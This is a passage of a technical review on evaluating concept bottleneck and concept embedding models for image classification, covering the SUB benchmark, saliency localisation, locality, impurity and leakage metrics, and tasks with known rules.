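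4. Volunteers checked 40 images for each attribute. An attribute stayed only if they answered "yes, it is present" at least 90% of the time. Bader and colleagues also removed pairs in which too much else had changed or the species already had the attribute.

This left 768 pairs, covering 32 attributes, with 50 images each. In a separate test, volunteers were shown all the options for a body part and chose the one they saw in the image. They picked the intended attribute 94.0% of the time and avoided the removed one 96.8% of the time, so people can clearly see the new attributes.

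The images are less reliable as pictures of a particular species. Volunteers also judged whether each bird still looked like its reference species. More than half of the images passed for 27 of the 33 species, but more than 90% passed for only 10. Bader and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the images are meant to show known attributes in new combinations. That is a fair answer for the substituted attribute, but other features of the bird may also have changed, so an evaluator should not use SUB to score attributes that nobody checked.

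Each model gets two scores. $S^+$ is the share of images in which the detector reports the new attribute, and $S^-$ is the share in which it does not report the old one:

$$S^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{c}_{\text{new}}(x) = 1\big], \qquad S^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{c}_{\text{old}}(x) = 0\big].$$

Neither $S^+$ nor $S^-$ is informative alone. A detector that always answers "absent" has an $S^-$ of 100% and an $S^+$ of 0%. A detector that ignores the image and answers "present" with probability q has an $S^+$ of q and an $S^-$ of 1 − q, so their average is 50% for any q. The average exceeds 50% only when the detector reports the new attribute more often than the old one.

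The table shows this average alongside the published results, all in percent. "Graded" labels reflect how certain the annotators were, instead of being just 0 or 1.

| Model | Training labels | $S^+$ | $S^-$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | Class-level | 40.8 | 51.6 | 46.2 |
| Joint CBM | Class-level | 34.3 | 54.0 | 44.2 |
| One network per concept | Class-level | 0.39 | 100.0 | 50.2 |
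| CEM | Class-level | 45.7 | 87.2 | 66.5 |
| Independent CBM | Class-level, graded | 12.9 | 94.0 | 53.5 |
| Joint CBM | Class-level, graded | 5.78 | 94.0 | 49.9 |
| Independent CBM | Per image | 32.8 | 73.6 | 53.2 |
| Joint CBM | Per image | 27.1 | 67.1 | 47.1 |
| Independent CBM | Per image, graded | 11.2 | 91.6 | 51.4 |
| Joint CBM | Per image, graded | 6.06 | 92.4 | 49.2 |
| People | | 94.0 | 96.8 | 95.4 |

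Bader and colleagues conclude that every model detects the new attribute less accurately than chance, which they set at 50%. Every model's $S^+$ is below 50%, but that is the chance score only for a detector that guesses "present" half the time. A detector that guessed "present" only as often as a typical concept occurs would have a much lower $S^+$ and a higher $S^-$. The average of the two scores is well above chance for the CEM and between 44% and 54% for the other nine models, so the conclusion broadly holds for those nine.

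The independent CBM trained on class-level labels predicted the removed attribute in 48.4% of images and the new one in 40.8%, as one would expect from a model that works like a lookup table. In one example, a CBM given an image of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown predicted exactly the concept labels of an ordinary Blue Jay.

The model with one network per concept answered "absent" almost every time, giving an $S^+$ of 0.39% and an $S^-$ of 100%. Its concept accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs was 79.4%, about what a model that always answered "absent" would score if a fifth of the labels were "present". It had hardly learned to detect anything, so its result on SUB is weak evidence on whether separate networks help with grounding.

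A second study did not reproduce the CEM's good result. Alshami and colleagues ran SUB on their six models with labelled concepts. $S^+$ ranged from 28% to 34%, $S^-$ from 50% to 61%, and the average of the two from 41% to 46%. All six models predicted the old attribute more often than the new one. Their CEM averaged 42.5%, 24 points below the CEM of Bader and colleagues.

The CEM in the rerun had a concept accuracy of 96% on CUB, compared with 81.3% for the earlier one. The more accurate CEM may have fitted the class-level labels so closely that it relied more on the species. The studies may differ in other ways too, but an evaluator should not expect a model to do well on SUB just because it is a CEM. Testing one trained model may not be enough either, since $S^+$ for MCBM, the model with added noise, had a standard deviation of 18 points between training runs.

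Alshami and colleagues also varied the weight of the concept loss from 0.001 to 1. A larger weight generally raised $S^+$ and lowered $S^-$. Better detection should raise both, so part of this change may come from the model predicting "present" more often. An evaluator can check this without a cutoff by comparing scores within a body part. For example, the "yellow throat" score should be higher on images with a substituted yellow throat than on images with a substituted blue one.

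Large vision-language models did better, but still much worse than people. Bader and colleagues had six of them, including two versions of CLIP, choose one option for each body part, with "none" as an extra option. The models chose the new attribute in 39% to 47% of images, compared with 92.4% for people and 9.3% for random guessing. They chose the removed attribute in 18% to 27% of images, two to three times the rate expected from guessing. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The result still matters for the many concept models whose labels or features come from CLIP.

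### Finding the pixels behind a score

Localisation tests start from a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each pixel influenced a score. In the pointing game, the evaluator finds the map's highest point and counts a hit if it lies inside the annotated region of the concept. Pointing game accuracy is the share of images with a hit. The energy pointing game uses the whole map. If $A^+$ contains the map's positive values and M is 1 inside the concept's region and 0 outside it, the score is

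$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{h,w} M_{h,w}\, A^+_{h,w}}{\sum_{h,w} A^+_{h,w}}.$$

A score of 40% means that 40% of the positive influence lies inside the region. The baseline is the region's share of the image area, which is the score a map would get if its influence were spread evenly over the image. A pass requires a score well above this baseline.

Alshami and colleagues computed the energy version on maps made in three ways. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a late network layer, which produces a coarse map. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens this map with pixel-level gradients, and Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. The ranges below cover their six models, and the baselines come from the average region sizes they report for the training images.

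| Method | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26–40% | 11–17% | 6–7% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 53–68% | 20–23% | 8–10% |
| Input×Gradient | 22–29% | 11–12% | 5–6% |
| Baseline (evenly spread map) | 12% | 7% | 5% |

On Pascal-Part, two of the three methods score barely better than an evenly spread map, although five of the six models have a concept accuracy of 96% or 97%. Many of the parts are tiny. An eyebrow covers about 0.1% of the average image that contains one, so a coarse map cannot isolate it even if the detector does.

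Scores on CUB are higher partly because the target is easier. The CUB regions are the size of whole birds, so the score seems to measure only whether the evidence lies on the bird. A detector that infers the colour of the belly from the head would not score lower for doing so.

The choice of saliency method also changes which model looks best. On CUB, MCBM came last with both versions of Grad-CAM but tied for first with Input×Gradient. The rank correlation between Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient was −0.03 on CUB, 0.54 on PartImageNet and −0.37 on Pascal-Part. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on six models, but they don't support ranking concept models by one saliency method. Comparing a score with its baseline under several methods is safer.

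Alshami and colleagues also measure semantic coherence, which is how similar the highlighted regions of different images are according to a separate vision network. The models scored 46% to 52% on CUB and 34% to 45% on the other two datasets. High coherence would not prove that a concept is grounded, because a detector that always used the bird's head would be consistent even if the concept described another part.

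### The head as a stand-in for the rest of the bird

The patch model needs no saliency map, because each score comes from a single patch whose position is known exactly. The patches lie on a grid with steps of 8 pixels, and the one in row u and column v has its centre 16 + 8v pixels from the left and 16 + 8u pixels from the top. Saralajew and colleagues measured the distance d from the centre of the winning patch to the annotated position of the body part. They then computed the percentage of correct keypoints, or PCK:

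$$\text{PCK}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{d_i}{224} < \alpha\right].$$

Images are 224 pixels wide, so with α = 0.15 a patch counts as correct if its centre is within about 34 pixels of the part. The paper describes the divisor as the diagonal of the bird's bounding box, but the formula uses the image width. The diagonal of a 224-pixel square is 317 pixels, which would allow a distance of about 48 pixels. Anyone comparing PCK between papers should check which length each one uses.

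The test covered about 68,000 image-concept pairs for the model trained on class-level labels and 77,000 for the one trained on the workers' answers. In every pair, the concept was present, the worker was at least fairly certain, the part was visible and the detector had found the concept. The test excluded size, overall shape and primary colour because they have no single position.

| Body part | Class-level labels | Workers' answers |
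|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |
| All pairs | 42% | 48% |

A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so a random point would be correct roughly 7% of the time. Neither model did meaningfully better than that for tails and legs.

With class-level labels, the model mostly used the head to predict body, wing and tail concepts. Any patch that identifies the species helps predict all of that species' labels, and the head is often the most distinctive part of a bird. The 80% for head concepts is therefore less impressive than it looks, because a model that uses the head for every concept will get those right automatically.

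Training on the workers' answers lowered the ratio of head to body accuracy from 4.4 to 1.3. Overall PCK rose by only about five points because accuracy improved on other parts but fell on the head, so PCK should always be reported by body part.

A stricter test uses pairs of concepts that share a description, such as a yellow belly and a yellow crown. The evaluator checks whether the patch behind "yellow belly" is closer to the belly than to the crown. Guessing would score 50%. The model trained on class-level labels scored 51.9%, and the one trained on the workers' answers scored 56.9%. Better labels helped, but the model still often failed to distinguish similar-looking parts.

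Small patches limit how much of the image can affect a score, but they don't determine which patch the model uses. Saralajew and colleagues could not trace the scores of ordinary CBMs and CEMs in the same way because these models combine information from the whole image. They cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues that applied a keypoint test to standard CBMs built on eight networks. Most concepts failed the test.

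### Locality

The tests so far mostly change or locate the concept's own region. Raman and colleagues instead measure how much a concept's score depends on the rest of the image. They define the local region $L_j(x)$ of concept j as a smallest set of pixels that fully determines whether the concept is present. A detector respects locality if changes outside this region do not affect its score.

Their first measure, locality leakage, is the largest change in the score that anyone could cause without touching the local region:

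$$\max_{x'\,:\,x' = x \text{ on } L_j(x)} \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big|.$$

The second, locality intervention, uses only real images. It is the largest difference in score between x and any other image in the dataset with the same label for the concept:

$$\max_{x' \in X\,:\,c'_j = c_j} \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big|.$$

Despite their names, the first two measures don't capture leakage of label information or correction by a person. The third measure, locality masking, covers a region with a constant value. Relevant masking is the change in the score for concept j when the mask covers concept j's region. Irrelevant masking is the average change in that score when the mask covers the regions of other concepts that don't overlap with concept j's region. Raman and colleagues average all of these over the concepts. A detector passes if relevant masking is high and irrelevant masking is low, and the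 first two measures should be close to 0.

A bad result on locality leakage is hard to interpret because the altered pixels can form a pattern that would never occur in a photograph. The measure therefore shows that someone could manipulate the detector's score, but not what the detector normally uses. Raman and colleagues also tested a version that limits the size of the change and got somewhat similar results.

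Locality intervention avoids artificial images but does not hold the local region fixed. One yellow belly may be in bright sun and another in deep shade, so a soft score can reasonably differ between them. Because the formula takes a maximum, a single mislabelled photograph can determine the result, which is a serious weakness on CUB. Reporting a high percentile alongside the maximum would make the measure more robust. Masking is the easiest of the three to interpret and includes its own control.

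### Unfamiliar images and useful context

A detector may fail these tests because the edited image is unlike anything in its training data. Alshami and colleagues leave masking measures out of their suite because masks can introduce artefacts. Control masks partly address this objection, since an artefact should affect the control as well. CUB also allows a test without editing, because some of its photographs show a bird whose legs or tail are hidden. Researchers can compare the detector's scores on these with its scores on photographs of the same species where the part is visible.

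On SUB, many detectors reported the removed attribute at a high rate, so they apparently still recognised the species. This suggests that generated birds do not confuse them in general. The best control would be to run each detector on generated birds without a substitution. If it finds the blue crown of an ordinary generated Blue Jay but misses the yellow crown of an altered one, the generator is not the cause of the miss.

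Another problem is that saliency maps only estimate what a network used. Heidemann and colleagues advise using the pointing game cautiously and alongside other measures. Blurring can test a map directly. If a map highlights the belly but blurring the belly leaves the score unchanged, the map is probably wrong about that score.

The objection that models should use context, as people do, applies to these tests too. Raman and colleagues reply that a concept score explains a prediction only if it reflects the presence of the concept itself, and that a score based on context is less robust when the surroundings change. They accept that the local region of a global concept is the whole image, so evidence for it cannot come from the wrong place. Saralajew and colleagues argue more moderately that the evidence should match what a user expects the concept to depend on.

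The objection is stronger against removal than against substitution. Guessing from context is reasonable when the bill has been removed, just as it is when the tail is hidden, but not when a yellow crown is clearly visible. $S^+$ and $S^-$ are therefore the fairer test for a model designed to use context, and low removal accuracy is better read as a description of what that model's score means.

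## Measuring what else the concept scores carry

A detector can identify every concept correctly, using the right part of the image, and still produce scores that carry information beyond the concepts. Suppose two species both have grey legs, and the "grey legs" score is always 0.97 for one and 0.93 for the other. Both scores correctly indicate grey legs, but the difference between them reveals the species.

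Surplus information about other concepts is called impurity, and surplus information about the task label is called leakage, although some papers call both leakage. Measuring impurity requires only concept labels, so it is upstream evaluation in the strict sense. Measuring leakage also requires task labels and usually a probe, so it is on the border of upstream evaluation. Leakage results also apply only to the task tested. For example, the same grey-leg score could leak a lot about the species but nothing about the season when the photograph was taken.

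### Predicting one concept from another's score

Two detectors can have the same accuracy but very different impurity. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, trained two CBMs on artificial data with three independent concepts. One passed probabilities to its head and the other passed logits. Their accuracies were almost identical, but the correlations between the scores of different concepts were 0.02 to 0.04 with probabilities and 0.18 to 0.38 with logits.

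In real data, some correlation between scores is correct, because a bird with a yellow belly usually has yellow underparts. The oracle impurity score therefore uses the true labels as a baseline:

1. For every pair of concepts i and j, train a small network to predict the true label of concept j from the score for concept i alone.
2. Record the network's area under the ROC curve on test images. The results form a table π(ĉ, c) with k rows and k columns.
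3. Do the same with the true label of concept i in place of its score, which gives the baseline table π(c, c).
4. Combine the differences between the two tables into one number:

$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(\pi_{ij}(\hat c, c) - \pi_{ij}(c, c)\big)^2}.$$

No difference can exceed 0.5, so the oracle impurity score lies between 0 and 1. For three independent concepts, the true labels predict one another with an area of 0.5. If each concept's score predicts its own concept perfectly and the other two with an area of 0.6, the oracle impurity score is 0.16.

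The sum also includes how well each score predicts its own concept. A detector whose scores contain no information about other concepts, but predict their own with an area of only 0.8, gets 0.23. It looks less pure than the first detector even though it is only less accurate. A tester should therefore report the entries for i = j separately from the rest.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also constructed an extreme case with five concepts. Every score is between 0.95 and 1 if the concept is present and between 0 and 0.05 if it is absent, so a cutoff at 0.5 gives 100% accuracy. In the pure version, the position within the range is random. In the impure version, each range is divided into 16 slots, one for every combination of the other four concepts, and the score falls in the slot that matches the actual combination. Each score therefore encodes all five concepts through differences of about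 0.003. Concept accuracy would be the same for both versions, but the impure version would have an oracle impurity score of about 0.75 if networks predicted the other concepts perfectly from the slots.

Information about a concept can also be spread over several scores, none of which reveals much alone. The niche impurity score, from the same paper, is meant to catch this:

1. Compute the absolute correlation between every score and every true concept.
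2. For concept j, choose a cutoff β and set aside the scores whose correlation with j exceeds it. These form the concept's "niche".
3. Use a small network to predict concept j from the remaining scores, and record the area under the ROC curve.
4. Average over all concepts, and over cutoffs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.

A result of 0.5 means that the scores outside the niche contain no information about the concept. Unlike the oracle score, this measure has no baseline. If a good score has a correlation of 0.8 with its own concept, any cutoff above 0.8 leaves that score outside the niche, and the network predicts the concept easily. True correlations between concepts also raise the result. Computing the same quantity on the true labels and reporting the difference would remove the effect of those correlations.

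Parisini and colleagues, in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found that the niche score was very high even for hard models and tended to fall as leakage rose. They also object that the oracle score requires training many small networks (12,432 for CUB's 112 concepts, excluding the baseline) and varied widely across repeated runs on the same model. Their second objection is that it was well above zero for hard models, which they regard as free of leakage by construction. Some of that could be real impurity, though. If a hard detector reports a yellow belly whenever it finds yellow underparts, its "yellow belly" score contains too much information about underparts, even if the score is only ever 0 or 1.

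### Impurity scores without extra training

Other measures estimate the information directly, in bits. The entropy H of a variable is the uncertainty about its value, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 2 bits for four equally common classes. The mutual information I between two variables is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other.

Parisini and colleagues define an interconcept leakage score, which despite its name needs no task labels. For any two variables a and b, let J be their mutual information relative to their entropies:

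$$J(a,b) = \frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}.$$

The interconcept leakage of concepts i and j is the amount by which J for their two scores exceeds J for their two true labels, or 0 if it does not.

They estimate these quantities from the distances between neighbouring data points, so they don't need to train any networks. For hard models, the score stayed close to zero on every dataset they tried.

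The purity score in CBM-Bench measures whether each true concept has one predictor of its own. Alshami and colleagues first compute the uncertainty that remains about the true concept when the score is known, and about the score when the true concept is known. The sum of the two, V, is 0 for a perfect match. They convert it to an agreement of 1/(1 + V), and then subtract the second-best agreement from the best for each concept:

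$$P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(A_i^{(1)} - A_i^{(2)}\big).$$

Even a perfect detector has a purity below 1. If all concepts are balanced and independent, V between a perfect detector's score and every other concept is 2 bits, so the second-best agreement is 1/3 and purity is 0.67. If the concepts are independent but each appears in only a tenth of images, purity falls to 0.48. Testers therefore can't compare purity between datasets unless they divide it by the purity of the true labels.

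Hard models had higher purity than soft ones on all three datasets tested. Part of this difference may come from the formula. If the evaluator sorts soft scores into bins rather than applying a cutoff, any variation among scores that count as "present" adds to V, including variation unrelated to other concepts.

The three measures respond to different faults. The table shows their exact values for two balanced concepts with a correlation of 0.9, assuming perfect estimation. The "one answer" detector has learned concept A and reports it for B as well.

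| Detector | Mean concept accuracy | Oracle impurity | Interconcept leakage | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Names swapped | 95% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.36 |
| One answer for both | 97.5% | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0 |

Purity and interconcept leakage clearly expose the detector that merges the concepts, which concept accuracy ranks above the detector with swapped names. Neither metric can detect the swap, because purity uses the best-matching score for each concept regardless of its name, and interconcept leakage never compares a score with a true label. The oracle score responds to both faults only weakly, because concepts this closely correlated already predict each other with an area under the curve of 0.95. With independent concepts, the swap would raise the oracle score to 1.

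### How the detector's internal features are organised

A concept score summarises hundreds of internal features. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) measure how those features are organised. They study filters, the parts of an image network that each respond to one kind of visual pattern. They want each concept to have a compact group of filters used almost only for that concept, a property they call concept integrity.

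They sort the filters of one layer into 16 groups whose members tend to be active on the same images. They then compute $Q_{u,j}$, the absolute correlation between filter u's activity and the labels of concept j, and name each group after the concept it correlates with most.

Each filter's correlation with its group's concept is divided by its correlation with the concept it correlates with most. Group coherence is the average of this ratio over filters and then groups. A filter with correlations of 0.3 and 0.4 contributes 0.75. Concept coverage is the average share of a concept's relevant filters that lie in the group most selective for that concept. The integrity score is the geometric mean of group coherence and concept coverage, so a high value of one cannot make up for a low value of the other.

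On CUB, the ranking by integrity differed from the ranking by accuracy:

| Model | Coherence | Coverage | Integrity | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.610 | 0.409 | 0.500 | 90.8% | 65.3% |
| CEM | 0.759 | 0.172 | 0.362 | 91.5% | 68.8% |
| CBM trained for integrity | 0.858 | 0.443 | 0.617 | 90.6% | 68.7% |

The CEM had the best concept accuracy but the lowest integrity, because the filters relevant to each concept were scattered over many groups. It also ranked below the CBM on a set of animal photographs, but above it on CelebA. All figures come from a single training run. The third model's lead is also partly due to its training loss, which directly rewarded filters for being active together with others in their group.

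Integrity captures something the score-based measures cannot, but it is further from what a user sees. With 16 groups and 112 concepts, most concepts cannot have a group to themselves. Correlated concepts are a more serious problem, because a filter that responds only to yellow underparts correlates almost as strongly with a yellow belly. Coherence can therefore be high for a network that cannot separate the two. Huang and colleagues note that integrity does not show that the filters use the right visual evidence.

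### A formula for leakage

The study of leakage began in 2021 with Margeloiu and colleagues' arthritis models and Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment. Both papers compared a concept score with the true concept, but one reported errors in a grade and the other reported accuracy, so nobody could tell which model leaked more. Mahinpei and colleagues also informally checked how well one concept's probability predicted other, independent concepts, which was the starting point for the oracle impurity score.

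Parisini and colleagues put this comparison on a common scale. For one concept with score ĉ, true label c and task label y, their concepts-task leakage is

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c; y)}{H(y)} - \frac{I(c; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

The first fraction is the share of the uncertainty about the label that the score removes, and the second is the share that the true concept removes. Take four equally common classes and a concept that is true of two of them:

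| Class | Concept present? | Score without leakage | Score with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | Yes | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| C | No | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| D | No | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The label has an entropy of 2 bits. The true concept narrows four classes to two, which gives 1 bit of information about the label, or a share of 0.5 of its entropy. The score in the third column gives the same amount, so its leakage is 0. The score in the last column has a different value for each class, so it gives all 2 bits, a share of 1, and its leakage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Both scores are 100% accurate after a cutoff at 0.5. The area under the ROC curve is also 100% for both, because every image with the concept scores higher than every image without it.

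The formula compares amounts of information, not their content. Suppose the concept is present in classes A and B, but a score is high for A and C. The score carries 1 bit, the same as the true concept, so its leakage is 0, even though it is right about the concept only half the time. Zero leakage is therefore a good sign only if the detector also has high concept accuracy.

Because the formula takes one score at a time, it can also miss information that two scores contain jointly. Suppose two scores each vary at random between 0.8 and 0.9 when their concepts are present, but always equal each other for class A and always differ for class B. Neither score alone helps separate A from B, but the pair separates them perfectly. Averaging the formula over all concepts would not reveal this.

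A single hard score can leak only a little information. It is a yes-or-no answer, so it contains at most 1 bit, while 200 equally common species have an entropy of 7.6 bits. One hard score can therefore account for at most 13% of the uncertainty about the species, including what the true concept legitimately contributes. However, 112 hard scores together can contain more than enough information to identify every species.

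*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes artificial data for testing a leakage measure against a known amount of leakage. Some of the input features determine the true concepts, and an adjustable part of the remaining features affects the label through a separate leakage term. A sound measure should rise as the experimenter increases that part. CUB doesn't allow a comparable test because the true amount of leakage in it is unknown.

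### What makes a model leak

With this measure, Parisini and colleagues compared causes of leakage on three artificial and two real datasets. Leakage fell as they raised λ, the weight of the concept loss, but it levelled off above zero, at a higher value for logits than for probabilities. At a λ of about 10 or more, task accuracy dropped or leakage rose again, so a developer can't remove leakage by raising λ alone.

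The other causes of leakage lie outside the detector. Deleting a large part of the concept list increased leakage in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and λ. Using a linear head for a task that was not a linear function of the concepts increased it in 7 of 9. In both cases, extra information in the scores makes up for something the rest of the model lacks.

Measuring only a CEM's concept probabilities can give a misleading picture of leakage. As the weight on the concept loss increased, leakage in the probabilities fell, but the vectors passed to the head contained more and more information about other concepts. Leakage is also harder to measure in the vectors, because estimates of mutual information depend on the number of dimensions. Parisini and colleagues therefore compared the vectors of different CEMs with one another rather than with the yes-or-no labels.

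They also looked for a subtler effect of how CEMs are trained. During training, the correct concept value sometimes replaces the predicted one, so the head often receives the vector for the true state. On CUB and one artificial dataset, this vector became more informative about the label than the vector for the false state. They found no such difference on the other three datasets.

### Probes on frozen scores

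Probes are simpler than the formula and use all of a model's scores together. Saralajew and colleagues fitted linear probes to the scores, to the same scores after applying a cutoff, and to the CEM's vectors. The point of comparison is the model's own task accuracy.

| Model | Training labels | Own head | Scores | Scores after cutoff | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
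| CBM | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | |
| CEM | Workers' answers | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| CBM | Workers' answers | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | |

The difference between the first two accuracies shows how much of the CEM's performance bypassed its visible scores. It is 7.2 points with class-level labels and 15.3 points with the workers' answers. The CBM serves as a control because its head receives only concept scores, so nothing should bypass them, yet its gap with class-level labels is still 3.6 points. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that this may be because the CBM's head was trained together with the detector, whereas the probe was trained afterwards. A gap of three or four points is therefore weak evidence of a bypass. The evidence is strong for the CEM trained on the workers' answers, because a probe of the same type recovered all of the missing accuracy from the vectors.

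The cutoff made almost no difference to the models trained on class-level labels. Their yes-or-no answers alone identify the species in nearly 70% of photographs, so converting the scores to yes-or-no answers would not remove the information about species. When the CEM was trained on the workers' answers, the cutoff lowered its accuracy by more than 13 points, which means that its graded values contained a good deal of information that its yes-or-no answers did not.

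Saralajew and colleagues varied the design of one detector to find out how the information gets into the scores, using class-level labels throughout. Below, "separate" means each concept had its own projection of the image features, and "shared" means all concepts used the same one.

| Image area behind each feature | Projection | Training | Concept accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
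| Most or all of the image | Separate | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 76.2% | 16% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Separate | Joint | 70.6% | 55% |
| Most or all of the image | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5% | 65% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2% | 21% |

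Restricting the detector to small patches had the largest effect. But concept accuracy also fell, and less accurate concept scores would predict the species less well even if they had never contained extra information. The networks also differed in more than patch size, and Saralajew and colleagues did not test every combination of settings. They present the results as evidence about where the extra information enters, not as an exact breakdown.

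The effect of joint training is easier to interpret, because concept accuracy fell while probe accuracy rose. Shared projections lowered both.

A separate experiment suggests that the overall strength of the image features also carries information. In a standard CBM, a concept's logit is the product of the length of the feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. Saralajew and colleagues found that the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the scores. A long feature vector pushed many concepts to extreme values at once. When they fixed both lengths at 1, concept accuracy barely changed, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but task accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. They conclude that the lengths contain information about the species. The drop in task accuracy might also be partly a training problem, since fixing the lengths confines every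 score to between −1 and 1.

The true concepts also predict the species, so probe accuracy alone does not measure leakage. How much of the 72% counts as surplus depends on which labels are taken as the true concepts. The class-level labels identify almost every species, so relative to them the scores as a set contain no surplus. The workers' answers support only 37.5% accuracy, so relative to them about half of the 72% needs another explanation. The second comparison is more useful to someone who wants scores that describe the photograph, but anyone reporting leakage on CUB should state which labels they used. A linear probe can also miss information that a more flexible classifier could extract, such as whether the two scores described above match.

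### Whether leakage is always a fault

The argument against leakage is that it makes explanations misleading. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that uses concepts such as tumour grade to recommend cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model learns to encode signs of spread in the tumour-grade score, a doctor who reads the score sees only a grade and cannot tell what else influenced the recommendation. Correcting the grade may also change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

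The case for tolerating leakage starts from the same incomplete list. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real concept lists nearly always omit something the task needs. A model that uses only the listed concepts can't make up for the omission, however good its detector is. This comes from the researcher who led the work on impurity scores, and the argument is not that leakage is harmless in general. It is that some leakage is "benign", which requires two things:

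- The extra information covers what the image reveals about the label and the concepts do not.
- The information about each concept stays in the part of the model's representation that changes when a person corrects that concept.

The main evidence is an experiment on CUB with only 22 concepts. One model had an independently trained head that used just those 22 scores. The other, a hybrid, also passed 500 unnamed values to its head. An extra training loss penalized the hybrid's wrong species predictions when the true labels replaced all 22 scores.

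| | 22 concepts only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Area under the ROC curve for concepts | 93.9% | 93.7% |

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights in each head for every species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, about as many as between two copies of the concepts-only model with different random seeds. Without the extra loss, the overlap was only 2.0. The paper concludes that the hybrid model uses the concepts much as the concepts-only model does, and that critics have not said in what sense the hybrid is less interpretable.

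The accuracy gain is large, and giving it up would be hard to justify in many applications. The evidence on interpretability is weaker. As the four-class example shows, one would expect nearly equal concept scores with or without leakage. The five largest weights are poor evidence of the combined influence of 500 smaller ones, which must be considerable, since accuracy is 73% with the unnamed values and 48% without them. The size of a weight also depends on the scale of the value it multiplies.

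Parisini and colleagues, writing as critics, define a concept model as interpretable if its output can be traced entirely to the concepts it displays. The hybrid model clearly does not meet this definition. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This reply seems to confuse explaining the bird's species with explaining the model's prediction. Although the concepts-only model often gets the species wrong, and its 22 concepts cannot explain why the bird belongs to its species, they do explain why the model predicted what it did, because the prediction depends only on them.

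Both sides can cite the PartImageNet results, where the hard models hardly leaked but were useless for the task. The soft models classified well but leaked, and their listed parts explain very little of what they do. Parisini and colleagues would conclude that such a task is unsuitable for a concept model until someone adds more concepts. Saralajew and colleagues take a middle position and argue that extra accuracy is not necessarily a defect, but that developers should find out where it comes from before attributing it to the concepts.

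When the concept list is incomplete, it is safer to give the extra information its own channel. The hybrid model does this, so its 22 named scores could be pure and free of leakage, and a tester can check them with the measures above. In the cancer example, the extra information is hidden inside a named score, and the user has no warning. Parisini and colleagues warn, however, that the head may come to rely on the separate channel and ignore the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models hardly respond when a person corrects their concepts. Measuring the scores alone cannot identify these models, because the response also depends on the head.

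## What a test of concepts alone cannot settle

A detector can pass every test described so far and still belong to a model that is unfit for use. The concept list may leave out something the task needs, or the head may use the detector's outputs poorly. Finding these problems requires testing the model on a task, preferably one with a known correct rule.

### Two tasks with a known rule

Skirzyński and colleagues built two such tasks. In one, a model sorts their cartoon robots into two made-up types, Glorps and Drents. Seven body parts come in two versions each, hands come in six shapes and feet in ten, which makes 7,680 different robots. A fixed rule gives every robot a score:

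- 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears
- 8 points for pointy feet
- minus 3 for knees, minus 2 for elbows, and minus 16.5 for every robot

The probability of being a Glorp is σ(4.2 × score), where σ is the sigmoid function. A flat-footed robot with three of the six-point features and no knees or elbows scores 1.5 and is almost certainly a Glorp. With elbows it would score −0.5, and the probability would fall to 11%. A model given every feature would be right 99% of the time.

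The robots stand for decision support, where a person checks concepts and the model supplies the answer. The measure of success is the model's accuracy after corrections, compared with a black-box network. To save effort, the person corrects only robots for which a correction is likely to matter. For a set S of concepts, the responsiveness is

$$\text{resp}(S) = \sum_{a} P(a)\,\mathbb{1}\big[\text{the prediction changes when } S \text{ is set to } a\big],$$

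where P(a) is the probability that the detector assigns to the values a. If the detector gives knees a probability of 0.5 and the prediction depends on the knees, the responsiveness is 0.5. The person steps in when it exceeds 0.2, so "all concepts corrected" below means all concepts of the robots selected in this way.

The other task is to check completed Sudoku boards. A board is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. These 27 conditions are the concepts. The images mix printed and handwritten digits with small pencil marks. Half of the 1,000 boards are valid.

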